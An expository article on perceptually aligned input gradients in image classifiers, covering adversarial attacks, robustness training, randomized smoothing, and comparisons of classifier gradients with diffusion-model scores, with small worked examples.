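# Perceptually aligned input gradients and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

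## Input gradients, adversarial attacks and the observation that links them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" and "frog". Its input gradient is the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to those pixel values. The gradient has one number per pixel (three for a colour pixel) that gives the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter, and researchers can display these numbers as a picture. The picture looks like static for a classifier trained in the usual way, but it often shows the outline of the object if the classifier was trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues,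 2018) drew attention to this contrast, and gradients that resemble the object are now called perceptually aligned gradients.

"The gradient" is ambiguous until one says which output it belongs to. The raw class scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The gradient of that log-probability is therefore the loss gradient with its sign flipped. The logit gradient is a different object. As Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out, for a correct class y with probability p(y),

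loss gradient = −(1 − p(y)) · (gradient of logit y) + sum over other classes i of p(i) · (gradient of logit i).

So the loss gradient mixes the correct class with its rivals, and it shrinks towards zero as the classifier grows certain.

### A classifier with three pixels

A simple example is a linear classifier for images of three grey pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It computes a single logit z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1 and labels the image "cat" if z is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) gives z = 0.2, so its label is "cat", with a probability of about 55%.

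The gradient of the logit is the list of weights, (3, −2, 1). It shows that the first pixel counts most, that brightening the second pushes the prediction towards "dog", and that brightening the third pushes it weakly towards "cat". Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, describe the input gradient loosely in this way, as a pixel map of what matters to the prediction. The gradient of the loss, for the correct answer "cat", is (−1.35, 0.90, −0.45), which is the same map with its sign reversed and its size multiplied by 0.45.

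An attacker can use the same numbers to choose how to change the image. If each pixel may change by at most 0.05, the most damaging attack moves every pixel by the full 0.05 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the logit by 0.05 · (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.3. If the limit instead applies to the overall length of the change, the most damaging change points directly opposite the gradient.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Logit | Answer |
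|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 3 | −2 | 1 | | |
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | cat |
| Each pixel moved by 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.10 | dog |
| Step of length 0.06 along the gradient | 0.552 | 0.532 | 0.384 | −0.02 | dog |

The changes needed in a three-pixel image are easy to see, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why much smaller changes are enough in real images. If every pixel value changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the logit shifts by ε · m · n, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Even with an average weight of 0.01, the logit shifts by about 5.9 when each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

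Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. To human observers, the attack pattern, which is the sign of the weights, looked unrelated to 3s and 7s. In a linear model the gradient describes the computation exactly, so a gradient that looks meaningless may accurately describe a classifier that relies on patterns people do not recognise.

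In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) argued against methods that clean up noisy gradients before showing them as explanations. Attacks use the raw gradient, so a cleaned-up picture may hide pixels to which the model is very sensitive.

### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, as measured by a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, or about 8 levels in each of a thousand pixels. A classifier is adversarially robust at an image if its prediction stays correct for every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images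 it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A stronger attack can only lower that share, so the figure from any particular attack is an upper bound on the share of images at which the classifier is robust.

A deep network is not linear, and its gradient is a good guide only close to the image. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, each step is

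x ← Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. The attack usually begins from a random point inside the budget.

PGD can fail even when a classifier is not robust. Croce and Hein identified two causes, a fixed step size and a cross-entropy gradient that vanishes when the classifier is very confident. On one published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, PGD became far more effective after they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that rescaling the logits does not affect. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction,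 and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the classifier's output. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack cut the robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%.

### Ways to make a classifier robust

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

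where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack, in practice PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on the images the attack returns. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest L-infinity attacks they tried.

Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how it is used: the prediction is the class that the network returns most often when random Gaussian noise, of standard deviation σ, corrupts the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

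R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ),

where pA and pB are the probabilities of the most frequent class and the runner-up under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Unlike a robust accuracy measured by attack, this is a guarantee, although one has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

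Gradient-norm regularization adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. To a first approximation, an L2 step of length ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the length of that gradient, so a shorter gradient limits the damage of a small step. Drucker and Le Cun proposed the method in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data, and Ross and Doshi-Velez later revived it as a defence.

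### How the observation arose

Some work before 2018 hinted at the link. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the weights of their adversarially trained network looked more localised and interpretable than those of an ordinary one. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their regularized networks had smoother and more intelligible gradients on images of digits and letters, though they stressed that they could make no quantitative claim. They also ran a pilot study in which eleven people looked at attacked images, but not at gradients. On handwritten digits, participants read 16.4% of the images built to fool the regularized network as the attacker's target digit, against 2.0% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training made the gradients in their experiments look only slightly better, which is surprising given later results. This may be partly because they trained against a one-step attack.

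Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against PGD on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet regrouped into broad classes. They plotted the gradient of the loss with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradient followed edges and other features of the object in the adversarially trained networks, but had no coherent pattern in ordinary ones. They also ran PGD with a much larger budget than the one used in training. Against an ordinary network, this produced a noisy version of the original image, while against a robust network the result often looked like a member of another class. This second experiment is stronger evidence because a network can also resist PGD by having useless gradients, and following useless gradients would not turn one recognisable animal into another. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory".

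Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of a class, drew a blurry random seed from it, and followed the gradient to lower the loss for that class while staying within a set L2 distance of the seed. A single adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard network design, produced varied and fairly realistic ImageNet pictures this way, although it classified only 45% of test images correctly. With small changes, the procedure also filled in missing regions of images and turned sketches into photograph-like images.

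These pictures scored well on one measure of image quality and poorly on another. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, the method scored 259.0 on ImageNet, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated with real images and where lower is better, it scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues gave the likely reason. The pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often carry over from one network to another, so they inflate a score that depends on another network's confidence. The pictures also don't always show the object. One classifier trained to tell horses from zebras had picked up on backgrounds, and following its gradient did not meaningfully turn one animal into the other.

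Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training. They repeated the experiments with randomized smoothing, using a network trained on images with random noise but not on attacks. They changed each image to raise the target class's logit, averaged over noisy copies of the image, and estimated the gradient from 20 copies at each step. The target class appeared again, though often without overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Smoothing with more noise (σ = 1.0) tended to give one whole object, while less noise (σ = 0.25) gave scattered features. They named the property but did not establish its cause. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) later extended the finding to networks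 that label every pixel of an image.

In these experiments, Kaur and colleagues let the image move by an L2 distance of 40, which for a 224-by-224 colour image is a typical change of about 0.1 in every value. Certified radii for smoothed ImageNet classifiers are much smaller, nearer 0.5 or 1. The generated pictures therefore test the gradient far outside the region in which anyone had measured robustness.

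Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, complicated the picture from the other side. They trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with very small L-infinity budgets and attacked them with ten steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
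| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

In the plots by Aggarwal and colleagues, the loss gradients of all four adversarially trained networks visibly followed the image. This included the network trained at 1/255, which fails on more than 95% of images at 8/255, so visible structure does not indicate high robustness. That network is still somewhat robust, since it classifies a third of the images correctly at 4/255, where the ordinary network classifies almost none. The practical benefits did not grow steadily with robustness either. When networks were trained on photographed house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, the ordinary network scored 54%, the one trained at 4/255 scored 77%, and the one trained at 8/255 scored 69%.

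### One name for three phenomena

By this time researchers were using one term for different things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated them.

- **Highlighting.** The gradient at a given image picks out the features relevant to the class. This is what Tsipras and colleagues plotted, and it is what Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, mean by the term when they train classifiers for alignment directly.
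- **Generation.** Following the gradient for many steps produces an image of the target class. Kaur and colleagues gave the name to this ability.
- **Sharper averaged gradients.** Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image gives a cleaner picture than the plain gradient.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) devised the averaging method, SmoothGrad, to explain ordinary classifiers. They suspected that the gradient of a class score fluctuates sharply under changes to the image too small for people to notice, so its value at any single point is not very informative. They got the clearest maps by adding noise of 10–20% of the pixel range to the image and averaging about 50 gradients.

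SmoothGrad is closely related to randomized smoothing. The average of many gradients equals the gradient of the averaged output, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is the plain gradient of a smoothed version of that network. Kaur and colleagues computed the same kind of average at every step of their image generation. Randomized smoothing classifies with the smoothed network, but someone who uses SmoothGrad only to draw the map still classifies with the original network, which is as easy to attack as before.

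Gradients can also be good for highlighting but not for generation, or the reverse. Highlighting concerns a single gradient at a real image, and that gradient could trace the outline of a cat without containing anything that would turn the cat into a dog. Generation adds up many gradients, most of them taken at images unlike any in the training data. Evidence of highlighting is therefore only indirect evidence of generation, and vice versa.

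### Judging by eye

In all of this early work, researchers judged alignment by whether a picture of the gradient, or an image made from it, looked right to them. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) reviewed the field in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* and found that the claim of human alignment rested mostly on visualizations. They knew of no formal validation and called for extensive psychophysics experiments, which would measure people's perception under controlled conditions.

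The look of a gradient map also depends on how one draws it. Smilkov and colleagues, who considered the quantitative evaluation of such maps an unsolved problem, listed several choices that matter. A few extreme values can leave the rest of the map almost black unless one caps them. Showing absolute values instead of signed ones made ImageNet maps clearer. Multiplying the gradient by the image, a common step, can make the image's edges appear in the map even when the gradient has none.

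Robustness could be measured as robust accuracy, but alignment was judged by whether a gradient looked like the object. Researchers therefore couldn't calculate a correlation between the two, rank two robust classifiers by alignment, or say whether Aggarwal's network trained at 1/255 was as aligned as the one trained at 8/255 or less so. Supporting a claim that alignment causes robustness, or the reverse, requires such comparisons. Srinivas and colleagues blame the purely qualitative criteria for the slow progress in explaining the effect. They instead measured how closely a classifier's gradient resembles that of a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images.

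## Why a classifier's gradient can be compared with a generative model's

A classifier estimates how probable each class is for a given image. A generative model learns which arrangements of pixels are common among real images and which are rare. Bayes' rule relates their gradients. The relation is exact if both models are perfect and the comparison uses the right gradient from the classifier, but real networks are imperfect and the usual comparison uses a different gradient.

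### The score and the class score

Suppose images come from a probability density p(x), which is high for pixel arrangements that resemble real photographs and extremely low for static. The score is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log-density with respect to the pixels. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) describes it as pointing in the direction in which the log-density grows most. For a noisy photograph, it shows how each pixel should change to make the picture more typical. The class score, ∇ log p(x|y), is the same quantity for images of one class y. If y is "cat", it shows how to make the picture a more typical cat. These scores are different from a classifier's raw class scores, the logits.

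Taking the logarithm of a density before differentiating removes the constant that makes the density integrate to one over all possible images. This is useful because nobody can compute that constant.

A harder problem is that natural images probably lie near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the data manifold. If they lie exactly on it, the density is zero everywhere else and the score is undefined. Song and Ermon solved this by adding Gaussian noise to the data, which spreads the density over the whole space. When they trained a network to estimate the score of clean CIFAR-10 images, the loss fluctuated irregularly, but it converged once they added almost invisible noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. In practice, then, the score of a set of images is the score of a noisy version of them, and researchers have to choose how much noise to add.

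Bayes' rule, written with logarithms, is

log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x).

The overall frequency of the class, p(y), does not depend on the pixels, so its gradient is zero. This leaves

gradient of log p(y|x) = class score of y − score.

The subtraction removes whatever would make the picture a better image of any kind, such as less noise, and keeps what would make it look more like class y in particular. The score is itself an average of the class scores, weighted by how probable each class is at that image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore write the gradient for a Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities, as

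gradient of log p(y|x) = class score of y − sum over all classes j of p(j|x) · (class score of j).

A background that is equally common in every class contributes the same amount to every class score, so it cancels.

### Reading the logits as a density

The corresponding formula for any softmax classifier, perfect or not, is

gradient of log p(y|x) = gradient of logit y − sum over all classes j of p(j|x) · (gradient of logit j).

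This is Croce and Hein's formula for the loss gradient with the sign reversed and the terms collected. It matches the Bayes-optimal formula term by term, with logit gradients in place of class scores.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, built a generative model on this correspondence. An energy-based model assigns each input a number, its energy, and makes the density proportional to exp(−energy), so that low energy means high density. Grathwohl and colleagues took the energy of an image x together with a label y to be minus the logit of y:

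p(x, y) = exp(logit y) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone, p(x) = (sum over y of exp(logit y)) / Z. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels Z and gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. Within one class, neither Z nor p(y) depends on the pixels. The gradient of log p(x|y) is then just the gradient of logit y. Under this reading every softmax classifier contains an implicit density over images, and its logit gradients are the class scores of that density.

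The implicit density can be very poor, because ordinary training optimizes only p(y|x) and does not require the summed exponentials to be larger for photographs than for noise. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore also trained their networks on the density, which makes them joint energy-based models.

### The shift objection

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that classification constrains the logit gradients very little. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves every probability, prediction and loss value unchanged. However, it changes each logit gradient by the gradient of g, and g can be any function.

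The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the effect. It can be given two logits, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". At the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), adding 10x₂ to both raises them from 0.2 and 0 to 5.2 and 5.0 and leaves the probability of "cat" at about 55%. But the gradient of the "cat" logit changes from (3, −2, 1) to (3, 8, 1), so the second pixel, which counted against "cat" before, now appears to be the strongest evidence for it.

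The same trick works on deep networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier that was deliberately altered so that its heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, tended to look the same whatever class the network assigned. Its output probabilities did not change. In ordinary training nobody chooses g, but *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that nothing in training pushes shifts of the logits to be systematically related to the image either.

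Three kinds of gradient escape the objection because g cancels in them: those of the log-probabilities, of the loss, and of the difference between two logits. For a Bayes-optimal classifier, each has a counterpart on the generative side:

| Classifier gradient | Does adding g change it? | Generative counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of y | Yes | Class score of y, but only for one choice of g |
| Log-probability of y | No | Class score of y minus the score |
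| Loss for correct class y | No | The score minus the class score of y |
| Logit of y minus logit of k | No | Class score of y minus class score of k |

None of the gradients that classification determines equals a class score on its own. This affects how to interpret the alignment experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, who took gradients before the softmax and, for ImageNet, compared them with class scores. Under the energy-based reading the two are equal, but a network can classify well without them matching, so any resemblance in robust networks needs an explanation other than good classification.

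Ganz and colleagues also work with logit gradients. They used a diffusion model and Bayes' rule to compute the gradient of the log-probability, then trained the gradient of the logit to point the same way. This mismatch between logits and log-probabilities is less serious than it looks, because if every logit gradient equalled its target, the logits would equal the log-probabilities up to constants, which is one particular choice of g.

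### Changing the implicit density

If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they have recognisable structure in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that training happens to bring the implicit density close to the data's true density. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and pushed the implicit density towards the data or away from it.

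To push it closer they used score matching, an objective that makes a model's score agree with the data's score without needing to know the latter. It minimises the average over the training images of

½ · (length of the logit gradient)² + (sum of the second derivatives of the logit, one per pixel value).

The first term makes the density flat at real images. The second makes it curve downwards around them, so real images lie near peaks. Srinivas and Fleuret also trained a network for the opposite effect by increasing the second term up to a set limit, a method they called anti-score-matching. They trained another network with only a penalty on the size of its gradient.

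They then started from random inputs, followed the gradient to raise one class's logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the result as that class:

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

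None of the generated images were realistic, though those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy. The 59% for the ordinary network probably overstates the quality of its images because, as with the Inception Score, patterns that fool one network often fool another. A more direct check was unfavourable to the ordinary network, whose implicit density was higher for images with added noise than for the originals.

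Consistent with the hypothesis, the logit gradients looked most like the object in the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and were noisiest after anti-score-matching. Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels ranked least relevant by each gradient with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy a classifier kept. The ordinary network kept more accuracy when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that logit gradients carry information about the implicit density and advised against using them to explain a classifier's decisions.

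The gradient penalty did best at generation, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret because it isn't explicitly designed to model the data. It is, however, the first of the two terms in score matching. Both successful methods also keep the gradient small at the training images, so the experiment can't show whether the visible structure came from the better match to the data or from the smoother network. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching would have effects like those of adversarial training, but left this for others to test.

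### Accurate probabilities, inaccurate gradients

Switching from logits to log-probabilities deals with the shift objection, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network's gradient is close to the true one. Two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change each component of the gradient by as much as mε, which is large if m is large enough. They also note that a little noise left over from training can dominate the loss gradient on confidently classified images, where that gradient is close to zero.

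In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) worked out how far accurate probabilities constrain the gradient. They studied this for classifier guidance, which uses the Bayes identity in the other direction by adding a classifier's gradient to the score of a general image generator to steer it towards a class. A wrong gradient steers the generator towards the wrong images.

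Their numerical counterexample has inputs with 50 coordinates and two classes. The true probability of the first class lies between 20% and 80% and depends only on the first coordinate. To construct the classifiers, they multiplied this probability by 1 + δ · sin(n · x₁) over part of the input space and raised n from 10 to 1,000, which made the sine term oscillate faster. With δ = 1/n, the excess cross-entropy (the amount by which the usual training loss exceeds that of the true probabilities) fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the log-probability gradient stayed at about 0.34. With δ = 1/√n, the excess loss fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, while the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

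Sahu and colleagues also proved that if the classifier meets the same smoothness conditions as the true probabilities of noisy data, an excess cross-entropy of ε² limits the mean squared gradient error to roughly d · ε, where d is the number of input dimensions. The dependence on ε cannot be improved, so even for a smooth classifier, cutting this error bound by a factor of 10 requires cutting the excess loss by a factor of about 100. They add that some of the conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

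This gives some reason to expect better gradients from robust classifiers, because robust training discourages steep local changes. Evidence from guidance also suggests this. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) reports that a non-robust classifier's gradients were unstable between neighbouring steps of image generation, even though the images at those steps differ only slightly in noise, and concludes that the gradients are unsuitable for guidance.

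### An example with two features

With an example small enough to solve exactly, one can set aside the errors of trained networks. Let there be two equally likely classes, A and B, and two independent, normally distributed features:

- Feature 1 has mean +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with standard deviation 1.
- Feature 2 has mean +0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B, with standard deviation 0.1.

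The two features differ only in scale. The class means are two standard deviations apart in each, so the features are equally informative, and either one alone would give 84.1% accuracy.

The log-odds, log p(A|x) − log p(B|x), are the difference between the two logits. Each feature's component of the gradient is the distance between the class means divided by the variance, which is 2/1 = 2 for feature 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for feature 2. The Bayes-optimal gradient is therefore (2, 20) everywhere. The optimal classifier predicts A when 2x₁ + 20x₂ is positive and is right 92.1% of the time.

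The class score of A is (−(x₁ − 1), −(x₂ − 0.1)/0.01), which always points back towards the mean of class A. At three points, the Bayes identity gives:

| Point | Class score of A | Score | Gradient of log p(A\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), on the boundary | (1, 10) | (0, 0) | (1, 10) |
| (1, 0.1), the mean of class A | (0, 0) | (−0.036, −0.36) | (0.036, 0.36) |
| (2, 0.2), further from the boundary | (−1, −10) | (−1.0007, −10.007) | (0.0007, 0.007) |

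On the boundary, the class score and the classifier's gradient are identical. At the mean of A, the class score is zero because no small change makes the point more typical of A, but the classifier's gradient is not zero because moving away from B still raises the probability of A. At (2, 0.2), which is only one standard deviation from the mean in each feature, the class score points back toward the typical member of A, and the classifier's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction, further away from B.

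Srinivas and colleagues use the class score only as a proxy for the Bayes-optimal gradient, reasoning that both lie along the same data manifold. Two vectors can lie along the same manifold without pointing the same way, so even a Bayes-optimal gradient could differ a good deal from the class score.

### Optimal but not robust

The optimal classifier in this example is easy to attack. The point (1, 0.1) is 2.01 from the mean of class B but only 0.20 from the decision boundary. This is because feature 2 is as informative as feature 1, even though its class means differ by only 0.2.

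Suppose now that one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to both features. The variances rise to 1.25 and 0.26, and the optimal gradient becomes (2/1.25, 0.2/0.26), or about (1.60, 0.77). The noise barely affects feature 1 but drowns feature 2. Applied to clean data, the classifier that is optimal for noisy data is less accurate and much harder to fool:

| | Optimal for clean data | Optimal for noisy data |
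|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the log-odds | (2, 20) | (1.60, 0.77) |
| Accuracy on clean data | 92.1% | 85.2% |
| Distance from (1, 0.1) to the boundary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.2 | 49.7% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training has a similar effect in this kind of problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyzes two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. For small attack budgets, fitting the model against an L2 attacker does not change the estimated means but increases the estimated variance in every direction. By the paper's formula, the increase in one direction is at most twice that in another, so the effect is close to adding equal noise to every feature. This turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the class means. In the two-feature example, noise of 0.5 raises the cosine similarity between the gradient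 and that line from 0.20 to 0.94.

Whether the optimal classifier is fragile depends on the data. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested this by fitting mixtures of Gaussians to real images of faces and digits and drawing new images from the mixtures. They therefore knew the densities and could compute the optimal classifier. In the "symmetric" datasets, every Gaussian had the same small variance off the manifold, while in the "asymmetric" ones, each class also had a component with a much larger variance. Changing the optimal classifier's answer on male and female faces took an average L2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly altered the face.

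However, a network can be fragile even when the optimal classifier is robust. This happened with convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on all 15 symmetric datasets. On smiling and non-smiling faces, the average successful attack had size 0.86 against the network, 2.23 against a support vector machine (an older type of classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes), and 3.14 against the optimal classifier. Training the network on up to a million images brought no significant improvement. A network's noisy gradients may therefore come from fragile features that are informative, as in the two-feature example, or from a failure to learn the optimal classifier. Comparing them with the true gradient could distinguish these cases, but only if the noise level of the reference does not hide the fragile features.

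### The noise level of the reference

In the two-feature example, which classifier looks better aligned depends on the noise level. The fragile classifier's gradient has a cosine similarity of 1 with the optimal gradient for clean data, and the robust classifier's has 0.52. When the reference is the optimal gradient for data with noise of 0.5, the fragile classifier's similarity is 0.52 and the robust classifier's is 1. Classifiers that ignore small, precise features, as many robust ones do, therefore look better aligned when the reference is a generative model evaluated at a substantial noise level.

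Very low noise causes a different difficulty. At (2, 0.2) the class score and the score agree to within 0.1%, so a small error in estimating either would be larger than the difference between them. Ganz and colleagues had this problem with diffusion models. At low noise levels the two estimates were almost identical and their difference looked meaningless, while at high levels the difference had little to do with the particular image, so they used medium levels. Srinivas and colleagues chose the levels at which the estimated score looked best, before they ran any comparison with classifiers. Choosing the levels first protects against tuning the reference to the result, but the reference still depends partly on human judgement of what looks right.

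## Scoring a classifier's gradient against a diffusion model

For each test image, Srinivas and colleagues compute the classifier's gradient and a diffusion model's score, then measure how similar the two are. They treat higher similarity as better alignment. Several steps in this procedure involve choices that could change the result.

### From gradient to similarity

Srinivas and colleagues take the gradient of the logits, before the softmax. On ImageNet and ImageNet-64x64, a version shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they use the gradient of the predicted class's logit. On CIFAR-10, they sum the gradients of all ten logits.

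The score comes from a denoiser, a network D(x, σ) that takes an image x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns its best estimate of the clean image. The formula is

score at noise level σ = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ².

The denoiser moves the image towards more probable images, and that correction, divided by σ², is the score of the noisy data. For example, if a single pixel's clean values are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the observed value is 0.8, and σ = 0.5, then the best estimate of the clean value is 0.5414, and the formula gives (0.5414 − 0.8)/0.25 = −1.03. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the noisy values have variance 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 and their score at 0.8 is (0.5 − 0.8)/0.29 = −1.03.

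Srinivas and colleagues use EDM diffusion models, published by Karras and colleagues in 2022, as the denoisers. The CIFAR-10 model was trained without class labels, so it estimates the score of images regardless of class. The ImageNet-64x64 model takes the class as an input, so it estimates the class score. They set the noise level σ to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on ImageNet-64x64. EDM models scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so this is heavy noise, equivalent to about 64 and 153 grey levels out of 255.

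Both results are arrays of positive and negative numbers, and neither the paper nor its supplement specifies how to turn them into images. As Smilkov and colleagues noted, a few extreme values can wash out the rest of a map. Two maps washed out to a nearly uniform grey would look similar whatever faint structure they held. For full-size ImageNet photographs, the resolutions also differ, because the score is computed from a copy shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking the gradient to match would average about twelve neighbouring pixels into one and remove much of the noise that makes an ordinary gradient look bad.

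The comparison itself uses LPIPS, a learned distance between images that Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, based on the internal activations of image classifiers. Here the classifier is AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. Each of its five convolutional layers describes every position in a picture by a list of activations. LPIPS scales each list to length one and computes

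distance = sum over layers of [ average over positions of ‖ w ⊙ (a − b) ‖² ],

where a and b are the scaled lists for the two pictures, w is a list of weights fitted to human judgements, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Srinivas and colleagues report 1 − LPIPS as the similarity. Two identical pictures score 1, but two unrelated ones need not score 0.

### Similarity rises, peaks and falls

Srinivas and colleagues applied the procedure to ResNet-18 networks on three datasets:

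| Dataset | Robust training | Gradient | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing or L2 adversarial training, each at many strengths, with 10 random seeds | Sum over all logits | Without class labels, σ = 0.5 |
| ImageNet-64x64 | L2 adversarial training | Logit of predicted class | With class labels, σ = 1.2 |
| ImageNet | L2 adversarial training, using networks that others had already trained | Logit of predicted class | The ImageNet-64x64 model, on shrunken photographs |

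On CIFAR-10, similarity rose gradually as robust training got stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength, and then fell, with all three training methods. On ImageNet-64x64 it also rose and then fell, and the fall came with a loss of accuracy. On full-size ImageNet it only rose, but Srinivas and colleagues had no excessively robust networks to test there. They published the similarities only as curves, so the trend is clearer than the size of the changes.

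As the curves suggest, images of the gradients look similar to the score near the peak but not at either end of the range. Srinivas and colleagues call the networks near the peak "Bayes-aligned" and explain them by off-manifold robustness, meaning that the networks' output changes less for perturbations that leave the data manifold than for those along it.

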